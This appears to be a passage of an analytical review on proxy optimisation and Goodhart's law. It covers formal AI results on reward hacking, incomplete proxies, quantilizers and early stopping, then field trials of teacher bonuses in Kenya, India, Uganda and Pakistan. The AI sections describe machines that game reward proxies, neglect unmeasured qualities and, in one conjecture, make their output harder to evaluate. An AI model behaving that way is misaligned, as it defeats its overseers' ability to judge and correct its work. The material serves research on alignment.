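At the start the squares add up to 90, which is below the limit, so the machine can initially raise the proxy without lowering any other attribute. After that, every gain comes at the expense of diversity and well-being. This exchange increases true value at first, because the limit applies to squares, so a low attribute can be raised by more than a high one is lowered. True value peaks when all four attributes equal 5, but the machine continues past that point because the proxy can still rise. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress while true value fell to 14.1.

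Adding attributes to the proxy may not prevent a loss of true value. With three of the four included, the machine would finish at 17.3, below the 18 it started from.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the last row of the table. If the process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. The proof is that if diversity were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on revenue, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

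That step works only if the attributes compete, in the language of the multi-task model, so that lowering an unmentioned one always frees resources for a mentioned one. The theorem therefore does not cover a platform whose users come back more often and click on more advertisements when they enjoy the community. Cutting well-being there may reduce revenue, so a machine that maximises revenue would preserve some well-being.

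Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 concerns the size of the loss. It shows that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and a condition called *compactness* holds. The condition applies to the set of all combinations of attributes that the resource limit allows and that are worth at least a given level, however low, ignoring the floors. It requires, roughly, that this set has an outer edge in every direction, so that anyone who kept changing the world in one direction would eventually either run out of resources or drop below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to make the condition hold. If each attribute brings less and less value per unit of resources as it grows, the machine ends up giving away things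 that matter a great deal for things that hardly matter.

### How far the neglected attributes can fall

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* accepts Theorem 1 but raises two objections to the argument built on Theorem 2. One is that the argument depends mostly on the proviso about floors. Suppose there are two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, and neither can be negative. True value is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. A machine that maximises x ends with y at zero and x at about 4.25, so true value is also about 4.25.

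Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the person starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they start at (2, 2), so in the second case using the proxy leaves them better off. Compactness holds in both cases. The floor under beauty limits the damage, and the theorem gives no reason to think that real floors are low enough for the damage to matter.

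Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. If nothing can be worth less than some amount, then every state the resource limit allows is worth at least that amount, and without the floors the set of those states is unbounded. Yet a lower limit does not make a proxy safe. An S-shaped curve can convert x + y into a score between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then fails, but the machine still goes to the same corner, and the person starting from (3, 3) is still worse off.

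Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. A machine that maximises the proxy drives every unmentioned attribute to its floor, so it cannot reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3), not from (2, 2).

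Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Theorem 1 gives the final state, and the condition adds that this state is worse than the present. The condition is useful because people can judge whether it holds in a particular case. A head teacher can consider whether a school with the best possible scores and no teaching of untested material would be worse than the school as it is. This requires only ranking the two, not putting a number on the value of an education. But the condition describes only where optimisation ends. A proxy could do good for years before it did harm, and neither condition shows how long that period would last.

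Neth also defines the loss from using a proxy in two ways. Compared with the best feasible state, maximising happiness alone loses about 2.4 units, which is the most it would be worth giving up to find out the true objective and pursue it. Compared with the status quo, it loses 1.75 units starting from (3, 3) but gains 0.25 starting from (2, 2). A school district needs the first figure to decide whether to pay for better tests, and the second to decide whether to scrap a bonus scheme.

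### Freezing the rest, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to forbid the machine to change anything the proxy leaves out. On the website, this freezes diversity and well-being at 6, so the machine stops at the second row of the table, with a true value of 19.5. It misses the last half point, but it cannot reduce true value, because with everything else fixed, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. But enforcing the ban requires someone to detect changes in every attribute outside the proxy, including those the designer never thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this will probably remain difficult.

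The second remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. On the website, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/12 for the other two, so the original proxy contains the right attributes. At the peak all four sensitivities are 1/10, and after that, resources are better used on the neglected attributes. A designer who checks often enough can replace the proxy, or switch the machine off, before it goes past the peak. They prove that combining the two remedies reaches the best feasible state. In the combined method, the proxy at each step contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the others fixed.

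The guarantee for changing the proxy without freezing anything depends on the machine wasting nothing. A machine that would destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue could do serious damage before the first check, so the safest choice is never to switch it on.

Neth replies that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters. To know the sensitivities, the designer would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests the more modest rule of running the machine until things start to get worse, then stopping it and looking for a better proxy. On the website, this rule would stop the machine near 20.

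The designer then needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling. An audit measure can often show this even if it is too crude or expensive to serve as the objective. A quarterly survey of a few hundred users might be enough. Neth points out that harm may take time to appear and that true value may fall for reasons unrelated to the machine, so the survey would have to be prompt and would need a comparison group. The designer must also be able to switch the machine off.

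### The multi-task model with a machine as the agent

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model directly to AI. A machine divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only K of them. Quality in each dimension depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The machine has partly absorbed its designer's true priorities, so it gives the reward a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, and those priorities a weight of 1 − λ.

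Suppose a dimension has true weight w and the evaluation rewards it with weight r. Its *distortion index* is

D = λ·(r/w) + (1 − λ)

For an unmeasured dimension, r is zero, so D is 1 − λ, the lowest value any dimension can have. Wang and Huang prove that the machine never puts more effort into such a dimension than the designer would choose, and usually puts less. It abandons the dimension entirely only if λ is close to 1 or the first unit of effort brings too little benefit. In this respect, their machine is more like a conscientious teacher than like the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

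The index is useful because a developer can calculate it before releasing a system. The developer can work out from a reward model how much the score rises when an answer becomes longer or more flattering, whereas a school cannot inspect its teachers in this way to learn how each responds to a bonus. The developer still has to supply the true weights, for instance by asking experts, and the index cannot be calculated for dimensions that nobody has listed.

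Wang and Huang's prediction that a measured dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1 fails as stated, because the effort also depends on how that index compares with the others. Suppose there are three dimensions with equal true weights: accuracy, a pleasing tone, and caution, which is unmeasured. Let λ be 0.5, let the reward weights be 1.1 for accuracy and 10 for tone, and let quality grow with the square root of effort. The indices are then 1.05 for accuracy, 5.5 for tone and 0.5 for caution. With three units of effort to spend, the designer would put one into each dimension, but the machine puts about 2.87 into tone, 0.10 into accuracy and 0.02 into caution. Accuracy loses nine tenths of its effort because tone takes most of what is available, so a developer who used 1 as the threshold would wrongly judge accuracy to be safe.

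The fixed budget also rules out complements. In this model, effort spent on one dimension is always taken from the rest and never makes another dimension easier. Wang and Huang concede that an unmeasured dimension may benefit from effort on a related measured one, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, but argue that some under-investment remains. Even if it does, the designer can be better off than with no incentive. In the complements row of the earlier table, the bonus leads the teacher to do 0.57 units more untested teaching than on a fixed wage. The school would want 2 units more if it could direct the teacher's effort itself, so the bonus reduces the neglect but does not eliminate it.

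Wang and Huang's boldest claim is about AI systems that use tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a program that runs code. They prove that the share of quality dimensions an evaluation covers falls toward zero as tools are added, whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension, and each pair of interacting tools adds at least one more, since the system can use both correctly and still combine them badly. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would then cover at most 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and about 10 per cent with 100.

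The arithmetic is correct, but it gives every dimension equal weight. Most of the 4,950 pairs may hardly matter, and an evaluation that covered a tenth of the dimensions could cover nine tenths of the value. Wang and Huang also claim that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, but the earlier proof of theirs that they cite shows only that some distortion exists.

The other doubt is whether an evaluator has to list dimensions at all. A test of whether the finished program works, or a judge's reading of the final report, reflects thousands of interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, so it controls a fraction 1/N of the quality space. This reply is weak, because if the single score happened to equal the true weighted sum of all N qualities, a machine that maximised it would do exactly what the designer wanted. Even in their model, the machine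 receives the K measured dimensions as one weighted sum. The number of scores therefore matters much less than which dimensions affect the score, and by how much. A school inspector who gives a single grade after watching lessons may distort teaching less than a dashboard of twenty indicators that all depend on the same test.

Wang and Huang also propose a capability threshold. Below it, a machine spends all its effort on the work. Above it, extra work brings so little reward that the machine does better by using some effort to make its output harder to evaluate. If the change were sharp enough, a more capable machine could leave its designer worse off. They label this a conjecture and give only a partial argument, which assumes that evaluation gets no better as machines become more capable and is missing one step.

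### Scores that are almost right

A score equal to the true weighted sum would be harmless, but nobody has one, so it matters how closely a proxy must match it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a very strict standard. A machine's *policies* are its possible ways of behaving. A proxy is *hackable* if one policy scores higher on it than another but has a lower true reward. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

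Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the omitted kitchen is never worth more than a room that the proxy counts. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more than both together.

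The safe proxies are no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. One robot cleans the attic with probability 0.51 and otherwise does nothing, so its expected proxy reward and expected true reward are both 0.51. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. Its expected proxy reward is only 0.50, but its expected true reward is 1.5. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and is not constant.

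Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is demanding. It counts a proxy as hackable because of policies that training would never produce, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if fully optimising it leaves the designer worse off than some reference policy. The paper proves that its method of repairing a proxy rules this out. The looser definition is more useful for most practical decisions, and its comparison with a reference policy resembles Neth's comparison with the status quo.

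*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a proxy that is wrong only rarely can still do serious harm. Its simplest example is a railway junction with two switches and so four settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last is a crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three but gives the crash a score of 1 will lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to crash the trains. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a single error is still enough. For a continuous world, the proof constructs a proxy by adding a spike to the true value function at the worst state. The spike can be made thin enough to keep the error rate below any permitted level and to pass any test based on random samples.

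Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that if a state is bad but efficient, meaning that nothing in it can improve without something else getting worse, then some proxy of this kind leads to it. In the website example, a proxy that counts all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others ends with a true value of 12.8, lower than the 14.1 reached by the proxy that ignored diversity and well-being.

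Baker's cosine explains the difference. When the proxy is a weighted sum, the final true value on the website is 20 × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the proxy's weights and the true ones. The angle is 45 degrees for the two-attribute proxy and about 50 for the lopsided one. Including every attribute therefore doesn't help if the weights are badly wrong, which also undermines some of the optimism about single scores.

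These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call their spike not particularly natural, and estimating how often such errors occur would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to learn. Their theorems also describe a machine whose optimising power grows without limit. A weaker search might never find a thin spike, which motivates a different family of remedies.

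### Optimising less

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents on imperfect proxies in small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated networks of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. In the rest, the agents could optimise the proxy fully without such a drop. The drop was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward.

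Geometry can explain why optimising a proxy reward may at first raise the true reward and later lower it. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and the possible points fill a shape with flat faces. The proxy reward and the true reward are both linear functions on this shape. If the directions in which they rise fastest are less than 90 degrees apart, a first step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it has to change direction and move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

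This suggests a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, the machine should stop once a small step raises the proxy by less than sin θ times what an unobstructed step would. Up to that point, no true reward within the angle can have fallen. In the website example, where the angle is 45 degrees, the rule stops the machine exactly when true value peaks at 20. If the designer allowed for an angle of 60 degrees, the machine would stop as soon as the spare resources ran out, at 19.5. But a designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would let true value fall to 16.4, below where it started.

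In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It loses this much because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle, although only one of them is the actual reward. The rule also requires a bound on the angle. The designer could estimate this bound by having experts judge the true quality of a sample of behaviour, so early stopping requires only occasional measurement of the true goal instead of continuous measurement. In a large environment, even calculating how far the agent has moved takes a lot of computation.

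Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general argument for limiting optimisation. They study objectives that score only outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that pursues a random objective might change the world beyond recognition. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases. They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the objective to contain an amount of information that grows with how hard it is to identify a single safe outcome and with how many alternatives the machine would need in case the first ones were unattainable. In their illustration, describing one outcome takes terabytes, and the list of alternatives runs to millions or billions.

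Those figures depend on the assumption that learning how good one outcome is tells you nothing about any other. Human preferences have far more structure than that. For example, someone who dislikes one power cut will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. The theorem therefore probably overstates how much a designer has to specify.

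They call their positive result Goldilocks' law. However little information the objective contains, there is some objective and some degree of constraint for which the machine does better than the harmless, uninformed one. The constraint is a penalty for moving away from the uninformed behaviour, similar to the penalty developers use to keep a language model close to its original state. The result requires that some of the uninformed policies perform better than others in the real environment. The proof shows that a right amount of optimisation exists but does not provide a method for finding it, so a designer would have to try different penalty strengths and check each against an audit measure.

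A *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, limits optimisation without requiring anyone to measure the true goal. The designer starts with a trusted method of choosing actions, such as imitating people. The machine ranks those actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 1 per cent. The formal definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives each action in that fraction its probability under the trusted method divided by q, with an adjustment for ties. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted method. If that method would cause a disaster once in a million choices, a machine with q at 1 per cent would cause one at most once in 10,000.

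*Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and notes the difficulty of finding a trusted distribution. The guarantee weakens as the machine makes more separate choices. With q at one half, a single choice can at most double the probability of a disaster, but ten in a row can multiply it by 1,024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers sacrifice too much ability for the safety they provide, because they restrict what a machine can do everywhere, including where there is no danger. Cross and colleagues view them more favourably, because such machines might be easier to correct when a mistake in the objective is discovered.

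Quantilizers are less useful against the neglect of unmeasured work than against disasters. Their guarantee is valuable when the harmful action is very rare in the trusted source, but cutting corners that nobody checks isn't rare. If the people whom the machine imitates do it in one case out of five, a limit of 100 times that rate is above 100% and has no effect.

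## Randomised experiments that pay people for measured results

Theory alone cannot predict whether a bonus for one task will reduce effort on others, because that depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. Economists have studied this by offering bonuses to teachers in randomly selected schools, then testing pupils on something that did not affect the bonuses. Trials in Kenya and India had nearly opposite results.

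### Kenya: prizes for exam results

In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, picked at random from 100 that the education ministry considered in need of help. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) followed all 100 schools through the two years of the scheme and the year after it. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit, and were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a typical teacher's monthly salary. All the grade 4 to 8 teachers in a school won prizes if its average mark on the district exams, or its improvement since 1996, was good enough. Nearly half of the 50 schools won prizes.

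To discourage schools from raising their averages by pushing weak pupils out, the charity counted every pupil enrolled at the start. It gave those who missed the exams zero for the English essay and 15 out of 100 in other subjects, where guessing would earn about 25.

By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the prize formula. A standard deviation measures how widely marks are spread, and a gain of 0.1 lifts a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. About two thirds of the lead came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. Pupils who sat them averaged 38 marks, while an absent pupil counted as about 13, so each extra pupil who sat them added 25 marks, or 2.06 standard deviations. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which contributed about 0.14 standard deviations to the lead (0.07 × 2.06). Better marks among those who sat the exams contributed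 the other 0.08. The dropout rate, which the rule was meant to reduce, did not change.

The charity also gave its own exams, which were free to take and did not affect the prizes. In the second year, pupils in the prize schools gained about 0.14 standard deviations on the district exams but lost 0.02 on the charity's. The district exams were almost entirely multiple-choice, whereas the charity's exams that year mostly asked pupils to write in the answer. Score inflation would produce this pattern, but the difference between the two results is not statistically significant, and the margin of error on the charity's exams allows for a true gain of about 0.1.

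The teachers' behaviour supports the same conclusion. On unannounced visits, researchers found teachers absent about 20 per cent of the time, and attendance did not improve in the prize schools. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed in those schools said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere. Head teachers did report more "preps", coaching sessions held outside school hours. Teachers at these sessions tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, and pupils in the prize schools did relatively better on multiple-choice questions.

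*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2003), an earlier version of the study, divides teachers' effort into teaching that produces lasting learning and "signalling" that raises only the current year's marks. On this model, an exam taken after the prizes have ended can serve as an audit measure. A year after the scheme ended, the lead on the prize formula had shrunk to 0.03. Much of that fall occurred because teachers no longer had a reason to press pupils to sit the exams, so participation returned to normal. Pupils who sat them still scored 0.08 to 0.09 higher, but so many pupils had left the sample by then that the data are consistent with all of the gain having lasted or none of it.

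None of the unrewarded measures clearly fell. The Kenyan teachers seem to have added some coaching to their usual work without cutting much of that work, so the trial is better evidence of wasted effort than of harmful neglect. The coaching did have some value to pupils competing for secondary school places, but the number of places was fixed, so a pupil who gained one displaced another.

### India: gains in subjects that earned no bonus

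*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports on a trial in 300 rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher received a bonus based on their own pupils' progress. In another 100, all the teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the school's average progress. The remaining 100 had no bonuses. In the first year, the bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point by which average marks in maths and language rose, after the first five points. A rise of 12 points therefore earned 3,500 rupees, when teachers were paid about 8,000 rupees a month.

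After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in Telugu, the local language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although teachers received no bonus for results in those subjects. Some questions tested familiar material in an unfamiliar way to separate understanding from rote learning. Pupils improved as much on these as on textbook exercises.

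In *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan (2011) studied the half of the bonus schools that kept their bonuses for five years. Children who spent all of primary school under individual teacher bonuses scored higher than those in control schools, by 0.54 standard deviations in maths, 0.35 in language, 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies. The same cohort under school-wide bonuses had no statistically significant lead. More than half of the original pupils had left the sample by then. They left at similar rates in all three groups, so departures probably did not create the lead, but the figures describe only the children who stayed.

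The teachers do not appear to have put more work into science. Muralidharan and Sundararaman calculated how much better each pupil had done in maths and language than earlier marks predicted. After they adjusted for this, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to marks in the other two subjects. In second-year science the remaining difference was −0.05, barely distinguishable from zero. Teachers may even have given science a little less attention, but children who could read and calculate better learned more science anyway. In Baker's terms, maths and language marks were a measure with little distortion, because the teaching that raised them also served the wider goal.

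The difference from Kenya could have several explanations. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that where teachers normally do little, the gain from more work outweighs the loss from misdirected work. But Kenyan teachers missed a fifth of school days, compared with about a quarter for Indian teachers, so low effort can't be the whole explanation. The bonus also didn't improve Indian teachers' attendance. Like the Kenyan teachers, they reported more coaching. In bonus schools, 64 per cent of teachers said they had made special preparations for the tests, against 32 per cent in the others, and 16 per cent said they had taught extra classes outside school hours, against 5 per cent. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also suggest that exam preparation in India is not very different from the best ordinary teaching there. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

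The design of the two schemes is a more convincing explanation. An Indian teacher with an individual bonus earned more for every extra mark, whereas Kenyan teachers competed for prizes as whole schools. The Indian school-wide bonus was closer to the Kenyan prizes, and it was also the one whose effect faded. Kenyan teachers could gain easily under their formula by raising exam attendance, while in India outside examiners tested pupils at their schools. The Kenyan scheme was also announced for only one year at first, so teachers had little reason to work on improvements that would take longer.

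The Kenyan and Indian experiments also used different audit measures. Kenyan pupils were tested on the same subjects in a new format, while Indian pupils were tested on different subjects, partly with multiple-choice questions. As Glewwe and colleagues point out, exam technique could have helped pupils on those tests too. The Indian gains on written answers and unfamiliar questions make it unlikely that technique explains most of the result. But the result may not hold elsewhere. Two US experiments, in New York and Tennessee, found that bonuses for teachers had no effect on learning.

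### Pay for percentile

A bonus for average marks, or for the number of pupils who pass, can encourage teachers to concentrate on the pupils who are easiest to improve. Ugandan officials publicise results on the primary leaving exam and punish schools where many pupils fail. *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools* (Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2018) describes a school with 104 pupils in grade 6 and only 51 in grade 7, the exam year. The head teacher said she expected trouble from the district if pupils failed, so she had to "narrow the bridge" between the two grades.

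*Pay for percentile*, devised by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal, is designed to give teachers a reason to help every pupil. Officials group pupils from different schools who began the year at the same level, and rank each group by its marks at the end of the year. A teacher's bonus for each pupil is proportional to the share of the others in the group whom that pupil outscores. Suppose a group contains 101 pupils who began near the bottom, each from a different school. A teacher whose pupil outscores 70 of the other 100 receives 70 per cent of the maximum bonus for that pupil, even if the pupil would still fail the leaving exam. The teacher can earn just as much from the strongest pupil in the class. Barlevy and Neal proved that, if the contests are fair and the marks capture what matters, some size of bonus leads teachers to put the right amount of effort into every pupil.

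Gilligan and colleagues tested the scheme for one year with grade 6 maths teachers in 299 rural Ugandan schools. Teachers earned bonuses only for pupils who were present at an unannounced test at the end of the year. The bonus did not depend on whether those pupils were still at the school a year later, so this can serve as an audit measure. The proportion still attending was 60 per cent in the bonus schools and 56 per cent in the others. The bonus raised that proportion from 57 to 64 per cent in schools that had maths textbooks and had little effect in schools without them.

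In schools with books, pupils who started in the top half gained up to 0.19 standard deviations in maths. Maths results did not improve for other pupils, although the scheme paid as much for the weaker half. Teachers with and without books reported similar increases in effort, so Gilligan and colleagues conjecture that effort produces learning only when pupils have books they can use. However, the researchers did not assign the books at random, and schools that own textbooks may differ in other ways.

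It is unclear whether pay for percentile is worth its complexity. In a trial in 216 schools in western China, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (*Pay by Design*, 2019) found that it outperformed bonuses for a class's average marks or average gains, and that pupils of all levels benefited. In Tanzania, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, 2023) compared pay for percentile with a simpler bonus for each proficiency threshold a pupil passed. Both schemes raised marks. According to Twaweza, an East African education organisation, the simpler one worked at least as well and spread the benefits more evenly. It had several thresholds, so even a weak pupil may have had one within reach.

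Pay for percentile controls which pupils receive attention, but not which aspects of their education do. A teacher can still rank higher by drilling every pupil equally hard for the test.

### Pakistan: test scores or the head teacher's judgement

Andrabi and Brown (2025), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, measured some of what a ranking leaves out. Their experiment covered 234 schools in a large private chain in Pakistan. In some schools every teacher received a 5 per cent raise. In others the raise ranged from zero to 10 per cent, depending on how the teacher ranked against colleagues at the same school. Some of these schools ranked teachers by their pupils' progress, using Barlevy and Neal's percentile measure, and others by the judgement of the head or deputy head. The spread of raises was the same under both systems, so only the basis of the ranking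 differed.

The researchers tested pupils a month after the year ended, surveyed their attitudes, and recorded 6,800 hours of lessons. The table gives the effects compared with the flat raise.

| Outcome | Raise based on test scores | Raise based on head's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the final test (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Love of learning (standard deviations) | −0.09 | 0.00 |
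| Dislike of school (survey index) | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| Minutes of test preparation in a 20-minute observation | +0.58 | +0.11 |
| Days the teacher was present | +2.4 | +5.9 |

The final test helped determine raises in the first group but was only an audit measure in the second, whose pupils did just as well on it. Both groups also gained on questions from international tests and earlier grades, which teachers had no particular reason to rehearse. The test-based raises therefore seem to have produced some real learning. They also led to more lecturing, a harsher classroom atmosphere and about five times as much test preparation as the flat raise, though from a base of only 0.14 minutes.

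The damage to attitudes was small. Love of learning was lower under test-based raises than under the flat raise, but the difference could be due to chance. The difference from schools where heads decided raises is more reliable, especially for dislike of school. Pupils in those schools also concentrated better late in the test and after a difficult question, but Andrabi and Brown thought of checking this only after collecting the data.

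Raises based on a head teacher's judgement are a deliberately incomplete contract, since the head can reward helpful work that no formula covers. Heads can also be wrong or unfair. In the fifth of schools where teachers considered the head's ratings least accurate, these raises had no effect on marks. In related work that Andrabi and Brown summarise, male teachers received ratings about 10 per cent higher than women for comparable work when the ratings determined pay, but the gap disappeared when the ratings were only feedback. Heads in this chain observed lessons about twice as often as American principals do, so other schools might struggle to copy the result.

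### Factories, envelopes and the laboratory

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had found a similar advantage for discretion in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-task Principal-Agent Model* (2004). Participants played employers and workers in a game with two tasks, only one of which a contract could reward. The employer could offer either a piece rate for that task or an unenforceable promise of a bonus afterwards. Almost all workers on the piece rate neglected the second task, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts. But many employers who promised a bonus paid generously for good work on both tasks, and workers who expected this did both. Purely selfish employers would not have paid, so the result depends on a sense of fairness that the standard model leaves out.

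In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Yosuke Tanaka offered 126 workers in Chinese factories a bonus for the quantity they produced, and also tracked quality, which earned no bonus. Among workers on a flat wage, quantity rose a great deal and quality fell sharply. Among those who already earned a piece rate, quantity rose only slightly and quality did not change, perhaps because they had already shifted their effort toward quantity. The flat-wage result is the clearest case in these trials of a reward for one part of a job damaging another. The difference between the two groups suggests that a firm will underestimate the damage if it tests a new bonus on workers already paid for quantity.

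By contrast, Omar Al-Ubaydli, Steffen Andersen, Uri Gneezy and List found in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (2015) that temporary workers filling envelopes produced more and made fewer mistakes on a piece rate than on a fixed wage. The paper's explanation is that the workers did not know how closely the employer would check their work, and they took care because an employer who pays by the piece can probably count and inspect the pieces. If so, the effect should fade once workers discover that nobody is checking, and a short job gives them little time to find out.

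### When a reward changes why people act

In all of these cases a reward affects how people divide their effort, but it can also change their reasons for making that effort, which is called *motivation crowding*. Someone who helps out of duty or enjoyment may come to see the help as a paid service and stop when the pay seems too low. Unlike diverted effort, crowding can reduce the rewarded activity itself, and the reduction may last after the reward ends.

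The most famous example is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study by Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about three dollars, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine. One interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting and now felt they were buying extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents, whose original agreement did not say what would happen if they were late, learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. On that reading, the fine changed parents' beliefs but not their motives, much as the piece rate changed what the envelope workers believed.

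The study has held up better as evidence that a small penalty can backfire than as evidence of a general rule. It tested one very low fine at ten centres in one city, and a much larger fine would surely have brought parents back on time. Some laboratory evidence supports crowding out. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments in 1999 and found that people who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task were less likely to continue with it by choice afterwards. Other psychologists disputed how general the effect was. Field evidence is less supportive. A 2013 review by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim of field studies on rewards for giving blood found that nearly all of the rewards had increased donations.

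The teaching trials show little sign that pay crowded out teachers' sense of duty. If the Kenyan prizes had done so, results in the prize schools should have dropped below those of the other schools once the prizes stopped, and they did not. Muralidharan suggests that a fair bonus could strengthen motivation in a system where hard work otherwise does nothing for a teacher's career. The harsher lessons in Pakistan might reflect a loss of goodwill, but diverted effort explains them equally well. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to observe the same teachers after the test-based raises ended.

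### What a short trial can miss

Random assignment makes it clear that the bonus caused the change, but researchers can observe only the responses that people discover before the trial ends. The Kenyan schools' lead on the prize formula grew from 0.13 in the first year to 0.22 in the second. Some teachers learned only at the first prize ceremony that absent pupils counted against them. Investigators in India detected no cheating in the first year and two cases in the second.

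Researchers also protect their trials from gaming more carefully than a government might. In India, testing by outside examiners cost about 5,000 rupees per school each year, roughly half as much as the individual bonuses. A ministry could save money by letting teachers supervise their own pupils' tests, but the trial did not evaluate that version of the scheme.

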